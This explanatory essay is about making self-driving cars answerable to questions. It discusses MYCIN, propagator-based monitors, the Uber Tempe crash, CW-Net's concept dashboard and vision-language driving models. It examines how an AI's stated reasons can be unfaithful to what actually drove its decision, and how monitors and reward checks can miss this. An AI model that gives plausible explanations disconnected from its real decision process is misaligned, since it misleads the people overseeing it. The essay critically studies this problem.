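The person asking has to be able to understand the answer, which makes it harder for the answer to be faithful. Any answer short enough to follow omits some causes, so a carmaker can choose to include the ones that make its car look good.

How quickly a system must answer depends on what the answer is for. A driver deciding whether to take the wheel needs it within a second or two, but a crash investigator can wait weeks.

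Finally, the person has to be able to challenge the answer with another question. This lets her ask about whatever a short answer left out and catch some false answers. If a car reports that it braked for a pedestrian, she can ask whether it would have braked without the pedestrian. If it would have, the first answer was incomplete at best. But follow-up questions alone test only whether the answers are consistent with each other, and false answers can be.

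### The program that doctors could ask why

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. It reasoned with rules the researchers had obtained from medical experts. One rule was that if an organism was round and tested negative on a Gram stain, there was strong evidence that it was *Neisseria*. MYCIN asked the doctor questions about the patient and applied its rules to the answers.

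MYCIN's ability to explain itself began as a tool for fixing bugs. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project by its members, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that displayed the rule MYCIN was working on, written in the programming language LISP. The group realised that showing doctors the same rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's questions. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added another called HOW.

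In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands worked. In one consultation, the program prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It also displays the rule, separating the conditions already established from those still to be determined. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and replies that the category will help identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism was Gram-negative, it replies that the doctor entered that information.

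MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of each goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried and why any of them had failed. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the one rule that could have identified streptococcus and reported that the rule applied only to round organisms. The doctor could then ask why MYCIN hadn't classified the organism as round, and learn that the organism was definitely rod-shaped.

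Scott and colleagues list nine kinds of question that such a system should be able to answer, but what-if questions aren't among them. MYCIN also had trouble interpreting questions. It relied on a dictionary of about 1,400 words and 50 sentence patterns, and it had no memory of the conversation, so doctors had to spell out every question in full. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* adds that some simple questions could mean four or five different things.

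A deeper problem was that MYCIN contained its rules but not the medical reasons for them. A doctor could find out which rule the program had used, but not why anyone should believe the rule. So an answer can accurately describe how the program reached its conclusion without showing whether the program is any good.

The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who said good explanations were the most important requirement of such a system. The survey recorded what doctors said they wanted, but it didn't test whether explanations improved their decisions. Software has become much better at interpreting questions since MYCIN, but a self-driving car's network, unlike MYCIN, doesn't leave a list of the rules it tried.

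### Taking the car to court

Gerald Sussman, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted to bring back software that keeps track of its reasons. In *A conversation with Sussman on AI and asynchronous programming*, Lemmer-Webber (2015) recalls meeting him at a party and warns that she is reconstructing his words from memory. Sussman wanted a program to tell him why it did something, what it had expected to happen, and what happened instead. He said that if a self-driving car went off the road, he would rather take the AI to court than its developer.

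Lemmer-Webber at first took this for science fiction, but a court could examine a car's account of a crash, much as it would a witness's, without the car having legal rights. Sussman's demand that the car report what it had predicted would be particularly useful. If it had wrongly predicted that a parked van would stay still, investigators would know to look at how it predicts movement. He proposed to get such accounts from propagators, a style of programming in which each result carries a record of where it came from.

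Sussman later pursued the idea with Lalana Kagal in an MIT project called *The Car Can Explain!*. On the project's page, they predict that drivers will want to know why a car has suddenly taken control, and that police, insurers and injured people will ask who or what was responsible for a crash. Sussman and Kagal want explanations that a distracted person can understand, backed by enough detail to stand up legally.

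Their early software worked from CAN bus logs. It found when the driver braked and whether the car then slowed, and used models of the car's physics to explain events such as skids. This improved on a raw log, but explaining a skid in terms of tyres and friction doesn't show why a neural network turned the car. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, the thesis she wrote under Sussman and Kagal, Gilpin (2020) accepts that the behaviour of some parts of a car, such as deep neural networks, may be impossible to explain. She put monitors around those parts instead, aiming to produce explanations that people could challenge in a legal proceeding.

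Eben Moglen, a law professor and free-software advocate, introduced Gilpin's earlier talk in 2018. The free software movement had long held that a program's users should be able to read its source code. Moglen thought this right was becoming less relevant, and that the equivalent for this century was being able to ask an autonomous system what it is doing.

He has a point, since reading a neural network's code reveals very little about how the car will drive. But an answer, unlike source code, is only a report of what the machine ran, and it can be false. Asking the system questions can replace reading its code only if someone can check the answers. Sussman may have had this in mind when he told Lemmer-Webber that software freedom was a requirement for the system he wanted, though she wasn't sure what he meant.

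### What is she asking?

Miller sorts questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. A what-question, such as "What did you detect at the crossing?", asks for facts. A how-question asks which causes, if removed, would have prevented the event. Miller groups what-if questions with how-questions because both involve imagining a change to the situation. Why-questions are the hardest because answering them means undoing what happened and simulating alternatives.

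A what-if question can be about the past or the future. "Would you have stopped if the light had been green?" helps explain a past stop. "What would you do if the traffic lights failed?" can help someone decide whether to rely on the car. If Pomerleau had thought to ask "What would you do if the grass ran out?" before he reached the bridge, a faithful answer would have warned him.

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened instead of something else, and they often leave the alternative unstated. A passenger who asks "Why did you stop?" may mean "instead of driving on", and the answer is that a pedestrian stepped out. If she means "instead of swerving", the answer is that a cyclist was alongside. If she means "instead of slowing down earlier", the answer is that a parked van hid the pedestrian. All three answers can be faithful, but two of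 them will miss her point. A "why not" question, such as "Why didn't you swerve?", is often clearer because it names the alternative.

Naming the alternative also makes it easier to give an answer that is both short and faithful. *Explainable AI* (2017) takes up the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that someone explaining why one thing happened instead of another needs to know only what makes the difference between them. The passenger who asks why the car didn't swerve needs to hear about the cyclist, but not about the speed limit or the width of the road if they made no difference to that choice.

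*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns against confusing contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened instead of another, with counterfactual ones, which identify a small change that would have led to a different outcome. If a car stopped instead of swerving, a contrastive explanation might be "There was a cyclist alongside", while a counterfactual one might be "I would have swerved if the cyclist had been three metres further back". When there are only two possible outcomes, such as braking or not braking, the two kinds of explanation are harder to tell apart.

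*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted that all explanations involve an unstated alternative, and thought that older theories of explanation could account for this even if it were true. Car designers don't have to settle the question, because passengers often have an alternative in mind, and an answer that addresses the wrong one will be useless.

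"Why" can also ask for either a mechanism or a purpose, a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, but ball bearings are round because someone wanted them to be. "Why did you slow down near the bus?" could be asking for either. People tend to expect a purpose, because that is how they usually explain one another's behaviour. But a network that learned by copying drivers may slow down near buses only because those drivers did. In that case, "to let the passengers cross" would be a good reason to slow down, but it wouldn't explain why the network did.

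One conversation can draw on several sources of information. Miller imagines an entomologist questioning a program that has labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program points out the eight legs. When the entomologist asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to the examples it learned from. When he objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, it replies that it only classifies arthropods. A car that answered this well would need access to its sensor readings, its training data and a description of what its designers built it to do.

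### Different people need different answers

The table shows how much the useful answer depends on who is asking.

| Who asks | When | Typical question | Answer that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a partly automated car | During the drive | Why did you take over? | A few words, within a second or two |
| Robotaxi passenger | Before the ride | What would you do in heavy snow? | A plain account of what the car can and can't handle |
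| Robotaxi passenger | Just after a surprise | Why have we stopped here? | One cause, with the chance to ask more |
| Pedestrian | While crossing | Are you going to wait for me? | An instant signal that needs no training to read |
| Engineer | After a test drive | Would you have braked without the shadow? | A result that other engineers can reproduce |
| Crash investigator | Days or weeks later | What did you detect, and when? | A full timeline, with the data behind it |
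| Insurer, injured person or court | Months or years later | Did the car or the driver cause this? | An account that the other side can test |

The engineers' association IEEE has written a standard that similarly addresses different groups' needs separately. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft with testable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the final version, which covers automated vehicles. According to IEEE, the standard's guiding principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

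In the draft, the levels for users run roughly as follows:

- Level 0: no transparency.
- Level 1: the user gets clear information about how the system works, with example scenarios.
- Level 2: she also gets interactive training, in which she can rehearse using the system.
- Level 3: she can ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done.
- Level 4: she can ask what it would do in a given situation.
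- Level 5: the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to her needs.

Explanations on request begin at level 3. But a button that explained only the car's latest action would not make the car queryable, because the user couldn't ask about an alternative or follow up. Level 4 comes closer. Level 5 on its own resembles a very good display, since the system selects the information it gives the user. So a higher level isn't necessarily more queryable. It is also much easier to test whether an explanation appears promptly than whether it is faithful.

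### Hard cases

Many self-driving cars have a screen that shows the vehicles and people they have detected. This can reassure a passenger that the car has detected a cyclist, but it doesn't show what the planner did with that information. In the fatal Uber crash, according to Gilpin's thesis, the vision system kept changing its label for the pedestrian while the lidar detected something moving, and the software that combined the two ignored the object. A screen could have shown the pedestrian without showing that the car wasn't going to brake for her. If passengers could tap an object to see how the car had classified it, the screen would answer one what-question, but it still wouldn't explain why the car was turning.

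If only the manufacturer can read a car's crash recorder, the car isn't queryable by a passenger or a victim. The manufacturer's engineers may be able to question it, if they have the tools to rerun the drive. Calling a car queryable therefore makes little sense without specifying who can query it. Even full access to a recorder may not be enough. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* complains that the simple recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why, and that companies often handed over the data voluntarily.

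A conversational assistant with no access to the planner is harder to classify. It can immediately say in plain English why the car braked, and it can answer any number of follow-up questions. If it has the camera feed and a pedestrian is in view, it may guess that the car braked for her, and it will often be right. But it would give the same answer if she were in view and the car had braked for a shadow, so its answer is not evidence of what caused the braking. The assistant is only guessing, whereas a queryable system's answers have to be right because something connects them to the decision.

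That doesn't rule out every explanation produced by a separate process after the event. Well after the swerve, Pomerleau worked out what his network had been doing, and experiments like his can supply the connection that the assistant lacks.

The most awkward case is a person who sincerely gets her own reasons wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them.

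In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

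These experiments used trivial choices and were designed to hide the real cause, so they don't show that people are always wrong about why they act. A driver who took a longer route to avoid a school can probably give that reason accurately. But braking is usually a split-second reaction, so her explanation for it is probably less reliable. By the definition used here, people are queryable about only some of their actions.

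This weakens an argument that Sussman made to Lemmer-Webber. He compared a running program to a brain, since both are black boxes, and said that a person can still explain her reasoning. But people sometimes can't, and don't realize it. We already know a lot about what makes human drivers brake, so we usually have some idea what a driver will do next even if her account of her reasons is mistaken. A car's answers still need to be faithful. If a network is steering by the grass but the car reports that it is following the lane markings, its engineers will test it on faded paint and won't think to test it on a bridge, where there is no grass.

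## Systems whose answers come from the decision itself

One way to get faithful answers from a car is to have the same process make each decision and produce its explanation. MYCIN did this by showing doctors the rules it had just applied. But self-driving cars use neural networks, which MYCIN did not have. Gilpin's architecture leaves the networks unchanged and surrounds them with hand-written rules, recording how those rules reach each verdict. CW-Net, which researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026, instead changes the network that plans the car's path so that its choices must pass through a set of concepts with English names, such as "close to cyclist".

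### Values that carry their reasons

A propagator system, which Sussman wanted as the basis for software that can explain its own behaviour, keeps both the values it calculates and the steps that led to them, while most programs keep only the values. It stores values in cells connected by small programs called propagators. When the value in one cell changes, the propagators attached to it work out what follows for the neighbouring cells. The system stores each result with its premises, which are the initial measurements or assumptions it depends on.

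Gilpin used propagators to explain logs from a simulated car. One of them connects a tyre's pressure with how fast the wheel rotates. A soft tyre lowers the axle and so reduces the wheel's radius, which means the wheel has to rotate faster to cover the same distance. When the pressure cell changes to "decreasing", the propagator puts "increasing" in the rotation cell and records that this value depends on the pressure reading. Propagators can also work backwards, in this case inferring a soft tyre from a wheel that rotates too fast. Some cars detect low tyre pressure this way.

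An engineer can then query any cell. In one braking example, Gilpin queried the hydraulic pressure in the anti-lock brakes. The system's output was that the pressure was increasing, along with the two values used to infer this, the front brake pressure and the brake booster, and the premise, a change in braking during that part of the log. The command "inquire" shows one step of the reasoning, while "explain" traces the chain back to its start, much as a doctor could by repeatedly typing WHY to MYCIN.

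The stored premises have other uses. An engineer who suspects a sensor can withdraw its reading and see which conclusions lose their support. If a measurement conflicts with the model's prediction, either the model is inadequate or some part of the car has failed.

The explanations are only as good as the model, though. Gilpin says her models can't tell whether a wheel is slowing because someone braked or because the car is climbing a hill. A more basic limit is that she could write a propagator for a tyre because people understand tyres, but nobody knows how to write one for what a vision network does with an image.

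### A monitor around each subsystem

Gilpin therefore checks the output of such networks by putting what she calls a reasonableness monitor around each subsystem. If a vision network reports a mailbox crossing the street, the monitor picks out the subject and the verb and looks both up in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, where it finds that crossing is a kind of moving and a mailbox is an object. One of its written constraints is that only people, animals and vehicles can move by themselves, so it marks the report as unreasonable and gives the broken constraint as the reason. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor misclassified 18.

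A vision network produces labels, lidar produces a cloud of points, and the brakes and steering produce coded messages. To compare these subsystems, the architecture translates all their outputs into the same kind of short description, such as "large", "near" or "moving". The version Gilpin tested monitors three subsystems: vision, lidar, and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power.

When the monitors' reports conflict, a program called the synthesizer decides between them using a priority list:

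1. The passengers' safety
2. The passengers' sense of safety
3. The passengers' comfort
4. Efficiency, such as a quick route

Gilpin implemented only the first priority. Her rules define an object *x* as a threat at a given moment *s* like this:

$$\text{threat}(x,s)\iff\text{moving}(x,s)\wedge\text{near}(x,s)\wedge\text{large}(x,s)$$

The passengers are safe from one moment, *s*, to the next, *t*, if the car's velocity *v* stays the same and there is no threat at either moment:

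$$v(s)=v(t)\;\wedge\;\neg\exists x\,[\text{threat}(x,s)\vee\text{threat}(x,t)]\;\Rightarrow\;\text{safe}$$

The velocity here is a rough description and not an exact speed, so the condition is meant to rule out sudden changes.

The synthesizer starts from the goal that the passengers are safe and works backwards to the facts that would establish it, producing an argument tree with the goal at the top. The next level has two conditions, steady driving and no threats, and both must hold. The "no threats" condition has a branch for each object, which passes if the object is not moving, not near or not large. The descriptions from the subsystems are at the bottom of the tree.

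Someone who wants to know why the synthesizer reached a verdict can follow the tree down to the facts that support it. To ask what would have happened if something had been different, she changes a fact at the bottom of the tree and recalculates the verdict. For example, she might ask whether the passengers would have been safe if a large, moving object had been further away. Changing "near" to "not near" means the object is no longer a threat, so the answer is yes if the car was driving steadily and nothing else was in the way. These answers are faithful to the synthesizer's verdict because they come from the same tree that produced it.

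The tree can't show why the vision network reported a mailbox. The monitor receives only the report, so an engineer could learn that the network made a mistake but not which feature of the image caused it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver was not paying attention. Gilpin took the details from the preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents.

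According to that report, the car's radar and lidar detected Herzberg about 6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that the car needed to brake hard 1.3 seconds before the impact. But Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and had not designed the system to alert the safety driver.

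Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, a driving simulator, and she ran her architecture on the log. In outline, it handles the crash like this:

1. The vision monitor marks the changing labels as unreasonable, because one thing can't be an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. The synthesizer discounts the labels but keeps the fact that something is there.
2. The lidar description is of a large object moving nearby, which passes its own monitor.
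3. The tactics description is of a car carrying on at the same speed, which is reasonable if the road is clear.
4. The synthesizer checks the passengers' safety. The object is large, near and moving, so it is a threat, and carrying on is not safe.

The lidar report therefore outweighs both the confused labels and the decision to keep going. An investigator could ask why the synthesizer objected and trace the answer to the lidar. She could also ask whether settling on a single label would have changed the verdict, and find that it would not have, because the definition of a threat doesn't mention labels.

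The NTSB's final report, published in November 2019, attributes most of the changing labels to the lidar, which doesn't fit this division between an unreliable vision system and a reliable lidar. It puts the first detection, by radar, at 5.6 seconds before the impact. Every time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's previous positions, so at several points it treated her as stationary even though she was walking into the car's path. When it finally detected the emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it was designed to wait one second before acting.

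These corrections matter because a stationary object is never a threat under Gilpin's rules. If the synthesizer had received the output of Uber's software, it might have judged Herzberg harmless at those moments. It might have done better with Gilpin's own lidar program, which uses the raw points instead of Uber's labels. Even then, the synthesizer's output would have affected the car only if someone had connected it to the brakes.

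The rules have other gaps, as hand-written rules tend to. They don't count a fire engine parked across the lane as a threat, because it isn't moving. A car that brakes hard to avoid a child fails the steady-driving condition. The priority list includes only the people inside the car, so the rules protect a pedestrian only if she is large enough to count as a danger to the occupants. An engineer could find these gaps by reading the rules, which no one can do with a neural network, and fix each one she noticed.

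Gilpin also tested the architecture on an existing set of driving data into which she had inserted errors, for example by swapping a correct label for a wrong one. Without the synthesizer, the architecture passed on every error that any monitor flagged and was right in 85.6% of cases. Adding the synthesizer raised its accuracy to 93.5%, which cut the share of wrong verdicts by more than half. At the remaining error rate of 6.5%, a car that ran one such check every second would still get about four wrong a minute. Swapped labels may also be easier to catch than natural errors, which can be subtle and can affect several sensors at once.

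In both tests, the synthesizer analysed data but did not drive. Its account of the Tempe crash faithfully explains why it would have objected, but not why Uber's car kept going. Its answers could explain what a car does only if it controlled the car, which would then be driving by the synthesizer's rules.

### Concepts inside the planner

CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, starts from a neural network that already drives. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, an early version of the *Nature* paper, describe how the original planner works:

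1. The planner receives a description of the scene, *s*, from the perception system.
2. One part of the network, *H*, turns the scene into a list of numbers, *h*.
3. Another part, *G*, proposes *k* candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
4. An encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each path to give another list of numbers, *z*.
5. A final layer, *R*, turns each *z* into a score for how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do.
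6. The car follows the path with the highest score.

The planner learned to score paths from 80 hours of expert human driving. But the numbers in *z* are unlabeled, so nobody can tell why one path scored higher than another.

CW-Net removes *R* and puts two layers in its place. The first is a classifier, *C*, which converts *z* into probabilities for a set of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new scoring layer, *R′*, which receives only those probabilities. The car now chooses its path like this:

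$$\hat\tau=\tau_{\hat\imath},\qquad \hat\imath=\underset{i\in\{1,\dots,k\}}{\arg\max}\;R'\big(C(E(h,\tau_i))\big)$$

The planner computes the concepts for every candidate path, scores each path from its concepts alone, and picks the path with the best score. A dashboard shows the concepts for the chosen path as percentages.

During training, the researchers froze *H*, *G* and *E*, leaving the rest of the planner unchanged. They trained the classifier on scenes already labelled by type of situation, and trained the scoring layer to choose the same paths as the original planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that there were 130 million labelled scenes.

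Kenny and colleagues found that, in simulation, the planner with CW-Net performed within 1% of the original on every measure, even though CW-Net forces every decision through a few concepts. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in a public planning contest, although it was rather poor at starting from a stop.

The dashboard only displays information, so passengers can't use it to question the car, but the design could support questions. If a passenger asked why the car had stopped instead of driving on, a program could compare the concepts and scores the planner had already calculated for the two paths. To answer "Would you have stopped if you hadn't detected a stopped vehicle?", it could set the stopped-vehicle concept to zero and recalculate the scores.

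### Three stops on a test course

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real self-driving car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by an engineer and a researcher. In each of three situations, the driver was wrong about why the car was stopping.

In one, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. But the dashboard showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car set off.

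This is good evidence that the car's position mattered, but moving the car also changed its distance from everything else. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test. The car was also running a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts were a post hoc explanation and played no part in choosing the path, so the result can't support the claim that CW-Net's explanations come from the decision itself.

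In another situation, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. Just before each stop, the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and probability. The difference between the patterns with and without the cone scored below 2 on the researchers' measure, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

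Removing the cone showed that the driver was wrong, but not that the stopped-vehicle concept was responsible, since something else at that spot might have raised the probability and separately stopped the car. The reason to think the concept was responsible is that the architecture gives the scoring layer only concepts as input. Holding the concept at zero and seeing whether the car drove on would test this directly.

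If the stopped-vehicle concept made the planner stop, the explanation was faithful even though the detection was false.

In the most revealing test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, which would normally make a driver more confident. But the probability of "close to cyclist" never reached 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers investigated and found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had been choosing paths that would have hit him, and the car stopped only because a separate rule-based safety system overrode it.

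Without the dashboard, the driver could have watched any number of good stops and concluded that the planner was handling cyclists well. Pomerleau's network likewise drove well until the grass ended. In the cyclist test, CW-Net warned the driver before anything went wrong, which is what supporters of queryable cars hope for. The track tests had no control group, so we can't be certain that the dashboard caused the extra caution, but it's hard to see why a run of successful stops would have.

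The low percentage showed that there was a problem but not its cause. Kenny and colleagues suggest at one point that the planner may have had too few training scenes with cyclists, but more scenes would not have helped much if the planner had no inputs for cyclists.

### How far the explanations are faithful

Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a post on Motional's website, claims that if the car brakes, it is because a concept triggered it. The cyclist test is a counterexample, because a safety system outside the planner braked the car and none of CW-Net's concepts could have explained it. The explanations are at best faithful to the planner, but a passenger who asks why the car stopped wants to know about the whole car. A complete answer would also have to report when the safety system had taken over. That should be easy to add, since the safety system is rule-based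 and engineers can read its rules.

Other causes arise before the concepts are computed. CW-Net scores only the paths that *G* proposes. If the car failed to swerve because *G* never proposed a swerve, the concepts for the path it took won't show this, and *G* is as hard to interpret as before. Perception can also fail before the planner receives its input. In these cases the dashboard accurately shows how the planner scored its options, but not what went wrong.

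It is also unclear which planner CW-Net explains. Its scoring layer learned to imitate the original planner's choices, but two planners can choose the same path for different reasons. The explanations may be faithful when CW-Net is driving, but if a company ran the original planner on its cars and used CW-Net only in the laboratory, they would be guesses about the original planner's reasons, however closely the two agreed.

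The hardest problem is that the concepts may not mean what their names suggest. In the 2024 version, the classifier's average precision (the share of reported detections that are correct) was 23%, and its average recall (the share of real cases it detects) was 77%. If 100 scenes involved a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with these figures would detect 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the results published with the *Nature* paper also show errors in classifying concepts.

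It is odd that a planner could perform almost as well while relying on labels this bad. One possible explanation is that the scoring layer uses the exact probabilities, which can contain far more information than the concept names do. For example, the difference between 31% and 34% for "close to cyclist" might partly reflect a bend in the road. Researchers who study concept layers call this leakage. Joint training can encourage it, because adjusting the classifier to improve the choice of path can add useful information to a concept's probability even if that information is unrelated to the concept's name. The driving would then depend on the concepts, as the researchers claim, but people reading the names would misunderstand what information it used. The low precision doesn't prove that leakage occurred, since it may have another cause, such as missing labels in the test data.

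Even without leakage, a concept's name can be misleading. Suppose Pomerleau had trained his network on the same grassy roads, but with a concept called "following the road". The network could have learned to detect the concept from the grass. The concept would have matched its name on every road until the bridge, and its high readings would have reassured him. Kenny and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why.

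Engineers can test for this kind of mismatch by showing the car many kinds of stopped vehicle, with and without the usual surroundings, and checking whether the right concept activates. They can also change one concept by hand and see whether the car behaves as the concept's name suggests. Passing each test makes the name more credible, but only for situations like the ones tested.

### What the online studies measured

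In the 2024 version, Kenny and colleagues followed the track tests with an online study of 120 people. Participants went through simulations of the parked cars, the cone and the cyclist from the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and a control group received a generic one so that both had something to read. Everyone rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. The gap is about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

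The effect is less impressive than its size suggests, because the researchers chose three cases in which they already knew that the driver was wrong and the dashboard pointed towards the truth. Someone who believed whatever the dashboard showed would have done very well. A fairer test would include cases in which the driver was right and a false alarm from the classifier pointed elsewhere. The classifier's precision was 23%, so such cases might be common, and a person who gave up a correct belief because of a false alarm would be worse off for having the explanation.

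The *Nature* paper reports different online studies. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, using 99 participants who had passed attention checks. The concepts improved people's predictions of what the car would do, including during surprising events. Predicting behaviour is a better measure than disagreeing with a belief known to be false, because a prediction can turn out to be wrong. Speed and steering are also a tougher comparison than a generic explanation, since they tell people something useful about the car.

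The study of 99 people used recordings made on public roads in Las Vegas while a person drove the car. So CW-Net was not controlling the car, and participants were not responsible for supervising it. Tomov mentions collecting data on public roads but not who was driving, so readers could think CW-Net had driven the car around the city.

None of these studies shows that drivers who can see the concepts intervene at better times. Ana, who rarely overruled the car unless it was about to make a mistake, had to act on her prediction within seconds while watching the road. A driver who looks down to read a percentage may predict the car's behaviour better but notice a pedestrian later. According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of situations. They also acknowledge there that drivers needed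 time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them.

Seven of the nine authors worked at Motional, which makes the car, and one of them, Laura Major, is its chief executive. The company stands to gain if regulators and customers see its cars as understandable. Still, the paper discloses that a Motional planner chose paths that would have hit a cyclist, which could hurt the company's image. Tomov explains that the planner was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps. That makes the finding less alarming for Motional's passengers, but it also means that CW-Net has not yet been shown to find faults that engineers don't already half expect. An independent team could test this by hiding faults in a planner and counting how many of them safety drivers caught in time with the dashboard on and off.

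## Language models that answer for the car

CW-Net's dashboard shows only the concepts its designers chose, and passengers can't ask it anything. A language model can respond to almost any question in plain English, so several groups have built one into the network that drives the car. This combined network, called a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and produces both text and a path for the car to follow.

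A language model that answers for the car gives fluent answers whether or not they are true, and researchers disagree about how closely its words are connected to its driving.

### Networks that drive and talk

The British company Wayve built an early example. According to Automotive World, its LINGO-1, released in September 2023, commented on driving but did not drive. LINGO-2 followed in April 2024 and combined a vision model with a language model to produce a driving path and a commentary. Wood (2024) reports in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* that it was the first model of this kind to be tested on public roads.

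LINGO-1 described driving that it didn't control. LINGO-2 produced both the words and the driving path, but that doesn't guarantee that the words explain the path. *SimLingo*, which presents a later driving model, warns that a model's answers could be inconsistent with its behaviour unless they are grounded in its actions.

The chipmaker Nvidia tried to tie the two together by having the model produce its reason first. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a system that works like this:

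1. An encoder turns camera images and the car's recent motion into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes.
2. The language model generates a short reason, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead has stopped.
3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in about ten steps into a list of accelerations and curvatures.
4. The system converts that list into a path for the next six seconds or so.

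The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds, fast enough for Nvidia to have tested it in a car on city streets. In symbols, the model splits its task in two:

$$p(\text{reason},\text{path}\mid\text{scene})=p(\text{reason}\mid\text{scene})\times p(\text{path}\mid\text{scene},\text{reason})$$

The last term is the important one. The action expert receives the reason, so the path can depend on it. But the action expert also receives everything the language model extracted from the images, and the design allows it to choose the path from that information alone.

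Alpamayo-1.5, a 2026 successor, has the same architecture. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert draws on the matching layer of the language model, which holds the results for both images and text. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) assumes that the path correctly reflects the reasoning, but that needs testing.

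The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some other models produce text and a path from the same visual features without the path explicitly depending on the text. Designers have a practical reason to do this, since waiting for long reasoning is too slow in traffic. If a model generates its explanation after the path, the explanation can't have influenced the path. It might still be correct, just as a driver can be right about why she braked a moment ago.

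### Where the reasons come from

Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons from 700,000 video clips of people driving. Human annotators wrote the reasons for some of the clips, and AI models such as GPT-5 wrote them for the rest. Nobody had asked the drivers for their own reasons. The annotators and models looked for possible causes in the first two seconds of a clip, then used the next six to see what the driver did. This order was meant to stop them from citing something that happened only after the driver had decided.

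Nvidia also used GPT-5 to grade the reasons. GPT-5 might overrate its own output, but its grades agreed with human graders' 92% of the time.

Even a perfect label of this sort is an onlooker's explanation of why a person braked. The network learns to produce the reason an onlooker would give, and separately learns to brake where people brake. If it has learned to brake in response to some accidental cue, much as Pomerleau's network came to rely on the grass, no annotator will have mentioned that cue.

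Nvidia then trained the model further with rewards. One came from a language model that graded each reason from 0 to 5 against the label. A second was 1 if the path matched the text in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A third favoured smooth paths that avoided collisions and stayed close to the human driver's. This training raised the agreement between text and paths by 37%.

The agreement reward is useful, because a car that announces it is stopping while it speeds up is plainly unreliable. But it checks only the action. "Slowing for the pedestrian" matches any path that slows down, even if the car is slowing for a shadow. The reward for good reasons does check the stated cause, but against the annotator's account rather than whatever caused the network to choose that path.

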